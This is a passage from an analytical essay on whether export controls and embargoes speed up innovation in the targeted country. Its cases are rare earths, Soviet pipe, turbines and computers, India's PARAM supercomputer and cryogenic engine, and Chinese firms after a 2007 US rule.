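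In Acemoglu's model, such a recovery can happen when two inputs are easy to substitute, because the market-size effect then draws research to the more plentiful one. If the elasticity of substitution is above 2, the plentiful input should eventually become relatively more expensive. An earlier study put the elasticity between American and Indian cotton at 1.96, while Hanlon's own imprecise estimates were above 5.5. Hanlon also acknowledges that machine makers may have improved through practice, or learning by doing, rather than by deliberately redirecting their research.

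The British case clearly passes the first test, passes the second for Indian cotton, and passes the third only in a narrow sense. Machinery for Indian cotton almost certainly improved faster than it would have if American cotton had stayed on sale. But British mills still wasted more of the Indian cotton than of the American, and India's share of their imports was back to its pre-war level by the late 1870s. Most of them had little use for the improved machinery once they could buy American cotton again. Hanlon suggests that the lasting gains may have gone to mills in Japan, China, continental Europe and India, which used more Indian cotton and bought British machines.

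### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, lasers and other products. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and in September, during a territorial dispute, reports emerged that it had halted shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the element. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

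New supply came slowly. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and resumed work only in 2018. An Australian company's processing plant in Malaysia started production in 2013. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at the industries that used rare earths.

They ranked industries by how much of each rare earth element the industry needed, directly or through suppliers, and by how hard experts thought the element was to replace. They then searched for patents that mentioned rare earths and used a language model to pick out the ones for using the metals more efficiently or doing without them. For example, a Korean firm patented a position sensor with no rare earth magnet and gave the recent price rise as its reason.

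Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010 than it otherwise would have, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Chinese industries, which kept their access, showed no clear change in patenting or export growth. Demand for electric cars and wind turbines could explain some of the increase, since both use rare earth magnets. Alfaro and colleagues adjusted for each industry's total patenting, subsidies and foreign demand. They also point out that the surge in patents disappeared after 2015, when the export quotas ended, which fits a response to prices better than a lasting shift in demand.

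So effort rose. Productivity also grew faster in the more exposed industries, which is consistent with lower costs, but nobody measured how much rare earth metal went into each product.

It is harder to compare these outcomes with continued access, because the results are all differences between industries. If carmakers do better than textile firms, carmakers could have gained, or everyone could have lost and carmakers lost less. To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade in which China's restrictions make rare earths three times as expensive abroad as in China. In the model, real GDP outside China falls by between 0.013% and 0.029%, compared with between 0.041% and 0.076% when technology is held fixed. Innovation therefore removes well over half of the loss but doesn't turn it into a gain. In a different version of the paper's abstract, they make the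 stronger claim that technological adjustment offsets the welfare losses. The model isn't independent evidence that innovation responded, because they set the strength of that response to match their patent results.

Users had learned to get by with less, but 15 years after the first cut they still depended on China for most of their rare earths. In April 2025, China restricted exports of seven rare earths and of rare earth magnets. By October, according to the Institute for Progress (2025), its controls also covered products made in other countries and the tools and technical information needed to make them.

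### Why these cases favoured innovation

Rare earth mines outside China had a protected market, as French cotton spinners had, but they could not expand nearly as fast. French spinners were copying machines that already worked and were cheap. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and most French mills of the time probably ran their machines by hand. New firms could therefore start small, and they accounted for most of the growth in the early years. Reopening a rare earth mine took years and a great deal of money, and investors risked seeing China lift its quotas before the mine paid off.

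British mills could buy a usable substitute from the start, and they could turn to what was probably the best textile-machinery industry in the world. The war took away their raw material but none of the skills or tools they needed to adapt to another. Some people in the trade also expected the end of slavery to reduce American supply permanently, which made new machinery look like a safer investment than it would have during a short wartime shortage.

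Rare earths had fewer good substitutes, so they seem to fit the opposite case in Acemoglu's theory, where scarcity of a hard-to-replace input directs research towards using less of it. But firms in Japan, Europe and the United States still had their laboratories, equipment and other suppliers, and they faced high prices more than a lack of supply. Some cotton also got through in the earlier cases, as smugglers brought British yarn into France and some American cotton still reached Britain. A country under a complete and well-enforced ban would have fewer resources for adapting.

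The French case also differs from the other two because the blockade kept out a competitor's finished product. Suppose a French spinner can make a bundle of yarn for 12 francs while British yarn sells for 10. If a blockade raises the price of British yarn to 15, the spinner goes from losing 2 francs a bundle to making 3. Suppose instead that British yarn still sells for 10 francs, but losing access to foreign machines raises the spinner's cost to 16. The loss grows from 2 francs a bundle to 6. French machine builders now have the home market to themselves, but their customers are losing money and will not buy many machines.

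The same control can put different firms in each of these positions. A ban on selling AI chips to China removes a competitor for Chinese chip designers, but it also takes away a tool that Chinese firms use to train AI models.

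## The Soviet Union's response to Western embargoes on pipes, turbines and computers

French spinners, British mills and rare earth users all responded to high prices, but in the Soviet Union, ministries in Moscow decided what state-owned factories made and what the country imported. When an embargo cut off a product, planners could order factories to start making it, even if that hurt the factories' other customers. Western governments restricted sales of wide steel pipe in the 1960s, pipeline turbines in 1981–82, and computers throughout the Cold War. The political system was much the same each time, so differences between the three cases probably have more to do with the products and the embargoes.

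### Wide pipe and the Friendship oil line

By the late 1950s, oil discoveries between the Volga and the Urals had made the Soviet Union a large oil exporter. It planned a pipeline of more than 5,000 kilometres, called Druzhba (Friendship), to supply Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The Soviet section needed steel pipe about a metre wide, which Soviet mills made only in small quantities. The whole Soviet pipeline programme needed 2.5 million tons of wide pipe, and TIME's *The Allies* reported that Moscow had turned to Western manufacturers for 40% of it.

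In 1961 the United States proposed a NATO embargo on such pipe to delay construction, according to *What's in a pipe?*, a history of the dispute. The allies argued over whether pipe was a strategic good, and Britain strongly opposed the embargo. NATO nevertheless recommended in November 1962 that its members stop selling the pipe. The Soviet Union had already bought at least 1.03 million tonnes between 1959 and 1962, more than two thirds of it from West Germany, according to *Impact of Oil Exports from the Soviet Bloc Supplement* (1964), a report by the National Petroleum Council, the US oil industry's advisory body.

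The Friendship line was due in 1963 and opened from end to end in September 1964. NATO's *The Druzhba or "Friendship Pipeline"*, from the early 1970s, attributes the delay to the embargo, and the French original puts it at one year. One year is probably an upper limit on the delay the embargo caused. According to the National Petroleum Council, another cause was that Soviet planners had given gas pipelines priority over oil. Pipe was also already scarce before NATO acted. A CIA report from the early 1960s noted that work on a major gas line from Central Asia should have begun in 1960 but had started late because of a pipe shortage.

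Oil kept flowing while the line was unfinished because trains carried it to the sections that were ready, but rail was expensive. The National Petroleum Council estimated that moving a barrel from the Volga to the Baltic cost $0.90 by rail and would cost $0.31 by pipeline.

Soviet mills meanwhile learned to make large-diameter pipe. Figures in *Soviet Energy Technologies* imply that pipe at least 1,020 millimetres wide rose from about 2% of Soviet steel pipe output in 1960 to about 12% in 1965. In *Memorandum by the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)*, the US diplomat Llewellyn Thompson conceded that Western controls had to some extent led the Soviets to develop production capacity they would not otherwise have built, but argued that building it had slowed development elsewhere. The embargo doesn't explain all of the increase, because the government had been enlarging its pipe mills since the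 1950s and its pipeline plans gave it good reason to continue.

After NATO dropped the embargo in 1966, the Soviet Union resumed importing pipe, on a larger scale than before. According to *Soviet Energy Technologies*, imports equaled 58% of the wide pipe laid in 1961–75 and about 66% of that laid in 1971–75, though these figures probably overstate the dependence somewhat.

Imported pipe was more expensive than domestic pipe, but it was stronger and available sooner. It cost about $308 a tonne, or roughly 230 rubles at the rate at which Soviet exports earned dollars, while the better domestic pipe cost around 200. Domestic pipe seems to have been inadequate for gas lines running above 55 atmospheres, and from 1972 the newest lines ran at 75. Lines were also getting wider, reaching 1,420 millimetres. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) found that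 the country still could not mass-produce pipe of that size with the quality and strength such lines needed. By the time Soviet mills had mastered the pipe that NATO withheld in 1962, the best pipelines used better pipe.

The pipe case therefore meets the first two tests, effort and improvement, but little evidence suggests that the embargo left Soviet mills ahead of where open trade would have put them. If it had, the Soviet Union probably would not have needed to import more pipe in the 1970s, after its mills had had a decade of practice.

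### Turbines for Siberian gas

Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs a compressor station roughly every 120 kilometres. Soviet engineers preferred to drive the compressors with gas turbines, which burn gas from the pipeline. On the widest lines, bigger turbines were much cheaper. According to a Soviet source that the CIA cited, the capital cost per megawatt (MW) was 41% as high for 25 MW turbines as for 6 MW ones.

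The Soviet Union had been trying to develop 16 MW and 25 MW turbines since the 1960s. By 1980 it had assembled some prototypes but had no model in regular production, and it had imported at least 284 Western turbines. In *USSR* (1984), a report on these turbines, CIA analysts blamed the lack of progress partly on the imports, which they called a "safety valve". The gas ministry preferred Western machines because they were more reliable, and the planners were willing to pay for them. Too many design groups were working on the same problem, and nobody senior was pressing them to finish. The US government's own intelligence service was thus making much the same argument about imports that critics of today's chip controls make.

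In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, the United States embargoed exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The most prominent project affected was a 4,650-kilometre pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to the Czechoslovak border for delivery to Western Europe. Three European firms were to build 120 turbines of 25 MW for the pipeline using an American design, but they could not finish most of them without rotors from General Electric.

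One European company, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, had a licence to make the rotors. In June 1982 the United States extended the embargo to American firms' foreign subsidiaries and licensees, including those that had already signed contracts. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that Britain, France, West Germany and the other members of the European Economic Community did not intend to comply. The French and British governments ordered their companies to deliver. According to the CIA, breaking its contract would bankrupt the British turbine maker John Brown Engineering, but if it delivered, the United States could retaliate by cutting off the General Electric parts it depended on. President Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, less than a year after imposing them.

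The CIA had predicted in August that the sanctions would delay full deliveries through the new pipeline by about a year, to 1987. It also judged that even without any Western compressor equipment, the Soviets could equip the export line with turbines taken from domestic lines, though they would lose about 30 billion cubic metres of gas in 1985, or 5% of that year's planned output. Soviet leaders would probably have accepted this serious loss because they expected the export line to earn about $5 billion a year by the early 1990s.

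The Soviet Union responded to the turbine embargo with a crash programme. It had originally planned to make 14 of its 25 MW turbines in 1981–85, but the new plan called for 14 in 1983 alone. An aircraft engine factory in Kazan began converting retired airliner engines into 16 MW turbines. It made 5 in 1982 and aimed to make 55 in 1983. The CIA estimated that the total capacity of the 10–25 MW turbines produced each year rose from about 1,000 MW in 1981 to 2,100 MW in 1983.

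The planners managed this mainly by taking factory space from other products. A Leningrad plant that made turbines for power stations had to supply parts for the pipeline programme, as did major suppliers to the nuclear power industry, which was already behind schedule. The price of a pipeline turbine does not include these costs, so a study of the turbine industry alone would understate the cost of the response.

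The turbines worked badly. By 1988 the Soviet gas industry's own journal was publishing complaints about them, and a second report on the turbines, the CIA's *USSR* (1988), compiled the figures.

| Soviet turbine | Reported performance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 526 hours before an unplanned shutdown | 3,000 hours expected by its designers |
| 16 MW | 620 hours before an unplanned shutdown | Thousands of hours for Western turbines |
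| 16 MW, from aircraft engines | 10,000–11,000 hours before a factory overhaul | 41,000 hours for US models of the 1970s |

The ordinary 16 MW turbine was out of service 45% of the time. At that rate, a pipeline needs about 1.8 MW of installed turbines to keep an average of 1 MW running, which nearly doubles the real cost of the power. Each repair to a 25 MW turbine cost about 350,000 rubles, and engineers had made more than 200 technical changes to that model without much improvement. An editor of the journal thought the two purpose-built designs were no longer worth trying to fix and called for a new generation of turbines.

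The CIA attributed many of the faults to the rush. Factories had begun regular production before engineers finished testing the prototypes. A new turbine must run for a long time before engineers can find its faults, and more spending cannot shorten that time. But the older Soviet turbines had been unreliable too. *Soviet Energy Technologies* describes an aircraft-engine model that Soviet writers praised in 1978 for running 1,970 hours between breakdowns, although its guarantee called for 8,000 hours between major repairs.

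By the end of 1986, the new models supplied 47% of the compressor power on two big domestic pipelines, mostly through the converted aircraft engines. The 25 MW turbine, which the Soviet press had compared with the best Western machines, supplied only 6%. Imported turbines still provided more than 80% of the power on the export line. As far as the CIA knew, the Soviet Union had bought no more Western pipeline turbines after receiving those it had ordered before the embargo. But it had begun asking Western firms what they could supply.

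The CIA thought that without the embargo the Soviet effort to build new turbines "might have continued to flounder", but there are reasons to be more cautious about whether the embargo sped it up. Engineers had been redesigning the airliner engine since about 1979 and had a prototype by February 1981, ten months before the embargo. They had also tested the first 25 MW model. The Soviet Union planned to lay 20,000 kilometres of its widest gas pipelines in 1981–85, more than twice as much as in the previous five years, so it needed far more turbines with or without the embargo. The 25 MW turbine also wasn't a purely Soviet achievement, since West European firms probably gave a lot of help with redesigning its rotor.

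My best reading of this evidence would still give the embargo some credit for quantity.

Large-scale turbine production probably began somewhat sooner than if the gas ministry had been able to keep buying abroad. But the Soviet Union did not get a reliable turbine any sooner, and the rush may have delayed it.

### Copying IBM

CoCom restricted computers mainly by performance. Machines below a certain speed were fairly easy to sell to the Soviet bloc, while faster ones needed the approval of every member. CoCom raised the limits as older computers became common. The computer embargo lasted much longer than those on pipes and turbines, and computers improved much faster than either.

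Soviet engineers could design good computers. The BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow completed in the late 1960s, performed about a million operations a second. But the country's computer families could not run one another's programs, and users had little software. In the late 1960s the government decided to build one range of compatible machines, the Unified System or ES series, modeled on the System/360 that IBM had announced in 1964. Engineers in the Soviet Union and its East European allies copied the IBM instruction set so that their machines could run IBM software, but they still had to make the circuits, disk drives and printers themselves.

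Lebedev opposed the decision, and some other designers preferred a partnership with the British manufacturer ICL. The ES series then displaced much original work. The Minsk and Ural families ended, and many of their designers moved to the new programme. Original design survived mostly in scientific and military computing, where the BESM-6 stayed in production into the 1980s and Lebedev's institute developed the Elbrus machines. It is impossible to know whether the abandoned families would have done better. They would have used the same unreliable components, and someone would have had to write all their software.

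The embargo was probably not the only reason the Soviet Union copied IBM's computers in the ES series. Even with free trade, it could not have afforded to import computers for most of its factories and offices, because it had to pay for them in Western currency. Copying IBM also gave it access to software worth much more than the machines.

But copying meant that Soviet computers lagged behind IBM's. The first ES computers went into production in the early 1970s, seven or eight years after IBM announced the System/360. IBM announced its successor, the System/370, in 1970, and the Soviet bloc's counterparts followed in the late 1970s, so the lag had hardly changed. Western estimates of the lag in the 1980s commonly ranged from about five years to more than ten, with some of the widest gaps in supercomputers and disk storage. Soviet computers kept getting faster, which passes the second test,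 but they were not catching up.

Espionage helped keep the gap from widening. In 1981–82 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence thousands of documents on how Soviet agencies collected Western technology to order for particular industries. The Soviet electronics industry copied American chips as a matter of policy. Engineers could learn from a stolen chip how its circuits were arranged, but much less about how to produce millions of them with an acceptable yield. Mass production required pure materials, precise equipment and long experience, all scarce in Soviet factories, and CoCom also restricted the equipment.

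### Central planning or the controls

The turbines are the best evidence that the Soviet Union could fall far behind without an embargo. According to the CIA, the standard Soviet 10 MW pipeline turbine of the 1970s came about 20 years after a Western machine of the same power. The Soviet gas ministry was buying hundreds of Western turbines during that decade. Civilian turbines had a lower priority than military aircraft engines, and the power machinery ministry lacked equipment to make the alloys that hot turbine parts need.

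Central planning held back some Soviet industries more than others. *Soviet Energy Technologies* compares two that imported little foreign equipment. The electric power industry developed its own technology quite effectively and exported turbines and generators, while coal mining fell far behind other countries. Gas pipelines relied heavily on imports and still carried much less gas than their size should have allowed. Planners seem to have done better with products that changed slowly and had one large, powerful customer. Computers, by contrast, changed quickly, and thousands of different organisations needed help using them.

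The way the Soviet Union traded also limited what it learned from imports. Thompson noted that a few central offices handled foreign trade and generally kept exporters away from the people who would use their products. *Soviet Energy Technologies* gives the example of about a thousand American oilfield pumps that Soviet buyers imported in the 1970s. One specialist believed that the pumps performed well below their potential because the buyers would not let the suppliers adapt them to particular wells or help maintain them. Soviet industry had almost none of the contact with foreign manufacturers that later helped China's chipmakers catch up.

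Central planning probably explains most of the lag in pipe and turbines, because the lag began before the embargoes and continued after them. The controls on computers lasted for the whole period, so there is no period of open trade to compare. They surely mattered more than the embargoes on pipe and turbines, particularly for chipmaking equipment, which spies could not steal in the necessary quantities. But the experience with pipe suggests that if CoCom had lifted its limits in 1970, Soviet users would have had much better computers within a few years, while the Soviet computer industry might have been no closer to making them.

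## India's response to being refused supercomputers and rocket engines

Indian computer designers, unlike Soviet ones, could buy good Western chips on the open market. When the United States restricted sales of supercomputers to India in the 1980s, Indian designers used such chips to build one in three years. India's rocket engineers took far longer to develop a substitute. In 1993 Russia backed out of a promise to teach them how to make an upper-stage engine, and their own version did not fly successfully until 2014.

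Many Indians believe both refusals made the country stronger. The chairman of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) said of the engine dispute, "Today, I thank the countries that denied the technology" (Telangana Today, 2026). Such gratitude makes some sense for the computers, but much less for the engines.

### The Cray that India bought and the one it didn't

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that the machine could also help design nuclear weapons, or that its technology would reach the Soviet Union. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the two governments were deadlocked over safeguards for a year before reaching a tentative agreement in December 1986. India had asked for Cray Research's two-processor X-MP/24, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor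 X-MP/14, a $20 million sale according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In November, a minister told parliament that the smaller machine met India's needs and that its processor was identical to those in the X-MP/24 (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987).

India got a supercomputer from the United States, but it was smaller than the one India wanted and came with strict conditions, though the usual Indian account, repeated in *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), is that the United States denied the sale. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine stayed under direct US security at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994. Indian press reports described aeronautical engineers being turned away when they wanted to use it for work on a combat aircraft and missiles.

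In a later sale that did collapse, Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in about 1990, but a dispute over how to keep it away from nuclear and missile work held up the export licence for two years. India pulled out in December 1992. By then the machine's technology was about 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer (Auerbach 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*).

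### Building a supercomputer from ordinary processors

The Indian government decided in 1987 to develop its own supercomputer and set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988 to do so. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, names the delays in getting the Cray as a major motive, along with confidence that Indian engineers could build one. C-DAC had three years and 375 million rupees to reach a peak speed of 1,000 megaflops, or a billion arithmetic operations a second. Apart from the Cray, India's most powerful computers at the time had peak speeds below 10 megaflops.

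Cray's machines relied on a few very fast custom-made processors, which India could not manufacture. C-DAC instead connected up to 256 transputers, small processors from the British company INMOS with built-in links for exchanging data. Each had a peak speed of about 4 megaflops. To forecast the weather on such a machine, a programmer can divide the map into regions and assign one to each processor. Each processor calculates the weather in its region for the next few minutes, exchanges results with its neighbours, and then repeats the process for the following few minutes.

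The drawback of using many processors is that they spend time waiting for one another, and some parts of a program cannot be divided among them. If a tenth of the work has to run on a single processor, 256 processors can finish the whole job only about ten times faster than one. C-DAC's PARAM 8000 reached its 1,000 megaflops in theory but only 100 to 200 in real applications. Weather forecasting, the original reason for wanting a Cray, was also hard to divide efficiently. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) found that networks of ordinary workstations could not compete with Cray-style machines at forecasting, though PARAM's processors were more closely connected than the workstations in such networks.

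C-DAC showed a 64-processor prototype in 1990 and completed the full machine in mid-1991, on schedule. The work took about 300 person-years, and C-DAC developed everything but the chips. For its next model, the PARAM 8600, C-DAC added a faster American processor, Intel's i860. A 16-node version did about as much useful work as the old machine had with 256 nodes. Much of the improvement in PARAM's performance therefore came from foreign chipmakers.

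### What PARAM cost

Patnaik puts C-DAC's initial budget at about $12 million, and Auerbach puts it at $10 million, the same as the price of the undelivered Cray. Patnaik's figure implies an exchange rate of 31 rupees to the dollar, which is about right for the mid-1990s. But in early 1991 a dollar bought only about 18 rupees, so the budget was worth about $20 million, the same as the price of India's first Cray. India spent the money on developing a design that it could build again and sell.

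By 1993 C-DAC had sold 14 machines, some of them to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Auerbach gives a price of $350,000 for a PARAM, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray, and reports that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. Both comparisons probably overstate PARAM's advantage. The speeds are likely theoretical peaks, which parallel machines rarely approached in practice, and the price of a PARAM depended on how many processors the customer wanted.

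Cray's director of international trade affairs complained that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers, but any such competition was weak. In 1998 American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales to foreign rivals in the group of countries that included India, China and Russia. GAO found that all three countries still made supercomputers in small numbers, and that these machines were less powerful and of lower quality than American, Japanese and European ones.

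### How cheap Western machines overtook PARAM

C-DAC's lead over the computers India could freely buy did not last. According to Goodman and colleagues, American workstation makers also began combining processors, and increased the speed of their multiprocessor machines about a hundredfold in three years. By 1995 a single-processor workstation could match one processor of a late-1980s Cray. Makers sold thousands of these machines through dealers, so governments could not realistically track them.

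C-DAC could buy the same processors as the American firms, but chipmakers gave their biggest customers the technical details first. Goodman and colleagues expected projects like C-DAC's to lag by months or years, and expected few of them to make financial sense. But C-DAC kept building supercomputers. Its PARAM Padma of 2003 used IBM processors connected by a network C-DAC had designed itself, according to Netlib's *The C-DAC PARAM Padma*.

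The United States also relaxed its export policy. IBM installed a supercomputer at the Indian Institute of Science in 1994, less than two years after the Cray deal fell through, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*. By 2019, Crays held four of the top five places on Kuvelkar's list of India's fastest computers, including one at the same institute. C-DAC's own best machine was seventh.

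The restrictions clearly increased Indian effort, which produced a useful machine, PARAM, at a reasonable cost. PARAM probably also came sooner than it would have if India had been free to buy Crays, though it is hard to tell how much sooner. Indian researchers had built a four-processor computer in 1986, and several other government laboratories soon had parallel machines, but they were working under the same restrictions as C-DAC. With unrestricted access, Indian scientists would have had more computing power in the late 1980s and fewer home-built machines in the early 1990s. By the mid-1990s, Western machines were so cheap that the difference mattered much less.

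### An engine programme that began before the refusal

Most communications satellites orbit 36,000 kilometres above the equator. India's main rocket of the 1990s could send only about a tonne towards that orbit, but the satellites weighed two tonnes. By 1982 ISRO's engineers knew that the simplest and cheapest solution was an upper stage with a cryogenic engine, which burns extremely cold liquid propellants. The stage would use liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more thrust per kilogram than other propellants.

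ISRO had long been interested in cryogenic engines but repeatedly put other work first. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, it set up a cryogenics team in 1971 and closed the project a few years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered to share its cryogenic engine technology for 10 million rupees. ISRO declined because its engineers were busy learning to build a different French engine, the Viking. When ISRO asked for the technology in the 1980s, the price was 10 billion rupees.

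ISRO resumed studies in 1982 and tested a small engine with one tonne of thrust in about 1987. By then it also had a plan for a 12-tonne engine, but it estimated that developing one on its own would take 15 years, compared with six if it imported the technology. It approached the United States, Japan and France without success, and then turned to the Soviet Union.

In November 1990 the Indian government approved a new rocket, the GSLV, with the 12-tonne Indian engine and a first launch planned for 1995–96. Two months later ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, for two complete stages with a 7.5-tonne engine and the technology to make more. The price was 2.35 billion rupees ($128 million). The Wire describes ISRO as having abandoned its own programme for the foreign partnership. The chance to import therefore displaced an engine project that had already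 been approved.

### Engines without the know-how

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to restrict exports of rockets that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. S. Chandrashekhar, an official at ISRO's headquarters, warned that the Glavkosmos contract broke the regime's rules, that the United States would impose sanctions and that Moscow would give in. "But no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me," he recalled in an interview quoted in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

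In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos, banning licensed exports to them, imports from them, and government contracts with them. The State Department offered to consider a waiver if they ended the deal (*US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992).

Cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because, according to The Wire, fuelling one and loading it onto a rocket takes days, and a military missile has to be ready at short notice. But knowing how to fit rocket stages together could help a country build long-range missiles, according to Frontline. Frontline also cites a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to the US Congress, which found that the US government was more concerned about the technology than the engines.

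In 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the rocket engine technology from India. In return it got a $400 million contract connected with the International Space Station and permission to launch satellites for Western customers. Under the revised deal, India eventually received seven flight stages and two mock-ups for ground tests, but no technology.

Down To Earth's *Indian officials optimistic* (1993) reported that ISRO's staff were confident they could develop the rocket engine themselves. They had some reason to be, since ISRO had completed a liquid hydrogen plant at its cryogenics centre in 1992, according to FlightGlobal.

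### Why the engine took two decades

Oxygen becomes liquid at −183°C and hydrogen at −253°C. Pumps turning at about 40,000 revolutions a minute have to push these liquids into the engine, according to ISRO's *GSAT-14*, a brochure for the 2014 launch. Metal parts shrink as they cool, so a bearing that fits well at room temperature may jam in flight. The engine also has to ignite in a vacuum and burn for 12 minutes.

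The first Indian cryogenic stage flew on 15 April 2010. Its fuel booster pump stopped shortly after the engine ignited, and ISRO lost the rocket and its satellite. ISRO redesigned the pump to allow for how its bearings and casing expand and contract, changed the ignition sequence, and tested the engine under high-altitude conditions. The next attempt, nearly four years later on 5 January 2014, put a two-tonne satellite into the intended orbit. By then ISRO had spent 3.36 billion rupees on the engine, according to SpaceNews. The same kind of pump malfunctioned on a 2021 flight. ISRO's *GSLV-F10/EOS-03 Mission Failure* attributes this to a leaking valve that had let the pressure in the hydrogen tank fall.

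ISRO had Russian engines to examine for much of this time, and the engine it flew in 2014 had the same 7.5 tonnes of thrust. But engineers can measure a bearing's clearance without learning why its makers chose it, which faults they accepted, or how many earlier versions failed. People acquire this tacit knowledge by doing the job and find it hard to write down. Soviet engineers had a similar problem with stolen chips.

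The Viking engine gives an idea of what the Russian contract might have provided. About 35 ISRO engineers did 100 person-years of work in France while the engine was being developed. ISRO then built its own version, the Vikas, which became a standard engine on Indian rockets. Nobody offered India's cryogenic engineers that kind of training after 1993.

C-DAC faced an easier problem in several ways. It could buy the parts India couldn't make, and its engineers could replace a faulty circuit board or change a program and try again the same day. It could also make up for slow processors by using more of them, as Chinese firms now do with AI chips. That approach doesn't work well for an upper stage. More engines burning a less efficient propellant add thrust, but they also add weight, and the rocket still gets less out of each kilogram of fuel.

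### What the delay cost

The GSLV first flew in April 2001 with a Russian stage, about five years later than planned. Frontline counts two successes in the six flights that used Russian stages. The Russian engine or stage caused two of the four failures, and ISRO's own booster motors caused the other two, so a finished cryogenic engine would not have solved all the rocket's problems.

Meanwhile, India paid foreign companies to launch most of its larger communications satellites. ISRO's chairman at the time of the 2014 flight put the fee at about 5 billion rupees for a 3.5-tonne satellite, against 2.2 billion for a GSLV launch, according to the Deccan Herald. The GSLV carried only about two tonnes, so it cost about 1.1 billion rupees per tonne, roughly a quarter less than the 1.4 billion for the foreign launch. With only one success in every three launches, the GSLV would have cost more. In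 the Lok Sabha's *Review of GSLV Programme* (2012), the government also acknowledged that the launch failures were likely to affect India's second Moon mission, Chandrayaan-2.

The refusal pushed ISRO back to developing its own engine, which it had already begun. The engine eventually worked, and the government told parliament in 2014 that it was about as efficient as other countries' engines. But it almost certainly arrived later than it would have with Russian help. ISRO had expected an import to take six years, or until 1997 counting from 1991. Even if the transfer had taken twice as long, as it might have in the chaos of 1990s Russia, India would have had the engine in 2003. ISRO had estimated that working alone would take 15 years, or until 2005 counting from the Indian engine's approval in 1990.

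ISRO may have learned more by solving the problems itself than it would have by copying a Russian design, as a defender of the popular story could argue. By February 2014 it was well into developing a cryogenic engine with three times the thrust, which Russian training might not have prepared it to do. But reaching that point took ISRO more than 20 years, and learning to build the Viking in France doesn't seem to have harmed its ability to develop engines.

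As with Soviet pipeline turbines, access to imports seems to have held back domestic work. The journalist Gopal Raj, quoted in Frontline, blames an "import culture" among ISRO's liquid-engine engineers for the agency's decisions on cryogenic technology. ISRO put its own project aside for a Russian deal, then lost the part of the deal it needed most. If every foreign supplier had clearly refused in the early 1980s, ISRO might have kept its project going and flown an Indian engine years earlier.

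## Chinese firms after the 2007 US rule on military end uses

A 2007 US rule allows a better comparison than the cases of the Soviet Union and India, which had no close counterparts that kept full access to the restricted technology. The rule restricted goods that some Chinese firms imported, while goods that other Chinese firms imported narrowly escaped restriction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed both groups in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* and found that the firms facing restrictions went on to do more research and apply for more patents.

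This is the most direct test of the claim that export controls speed up innovation in the target country. The evidence that firms put more effort into innovation is fairly good, particularly for patents on the restricted technologies. But the headline percentages are less reliable than they look, and Liu and colleagues did not measure whether anything became cheaper or better.

### A rule about the buyer's plans

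The rule applied to a short list of goods that American firms could otherwise sell to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) required a licence if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use the goods to make, operate or maintain military equipment. The exporter could still sell a listed machine tool to a civilian car factory without one.

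Officials did not expect the rule to affect much trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that about $5 million of goods a year would need new licences. Its draft of the rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006), put total US exports to China at about $41 billion in 2005.

Exporters probably pulled back further than the rule required. They risked fines and legal action if they misjudged a customer, and Liu and colleagues note that small firms especially had trouble tracing Chinese companies' ties to the military. American exporters seem to have been similarly cautious after the US restricted exports to Russia in 2014. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a study of those controls, found that affected firms also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries. The 2007 rule did let approved civilian buyers in China import certain goods without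 individual licences, but most Chinese firms could not meet the requirements.

### The goods that officials dropped

The 2006 draft drew 57 public comments, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. The Bureau then reviewed each item's military usefulness, its availability from other sources and the volume of American sales to China, giving the most weight to military usefulness. The review cut the draft's list from 47 entries to 31, some of which covered software and technical know-how.

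Liu and colleagues matched the physical goods on the list to six-digit customs product codes. The draft covered 77 codes, and the Bureau dropped 18 and kept 59. Liu and colleagues count a firm as treated if it imported any of the 59 controlled goods before 2007. The comparison firms imported at least one of the 18 dropped goods and none of the 59. The sample has 10,382 manufacturers, with data from 2000 to 2013.

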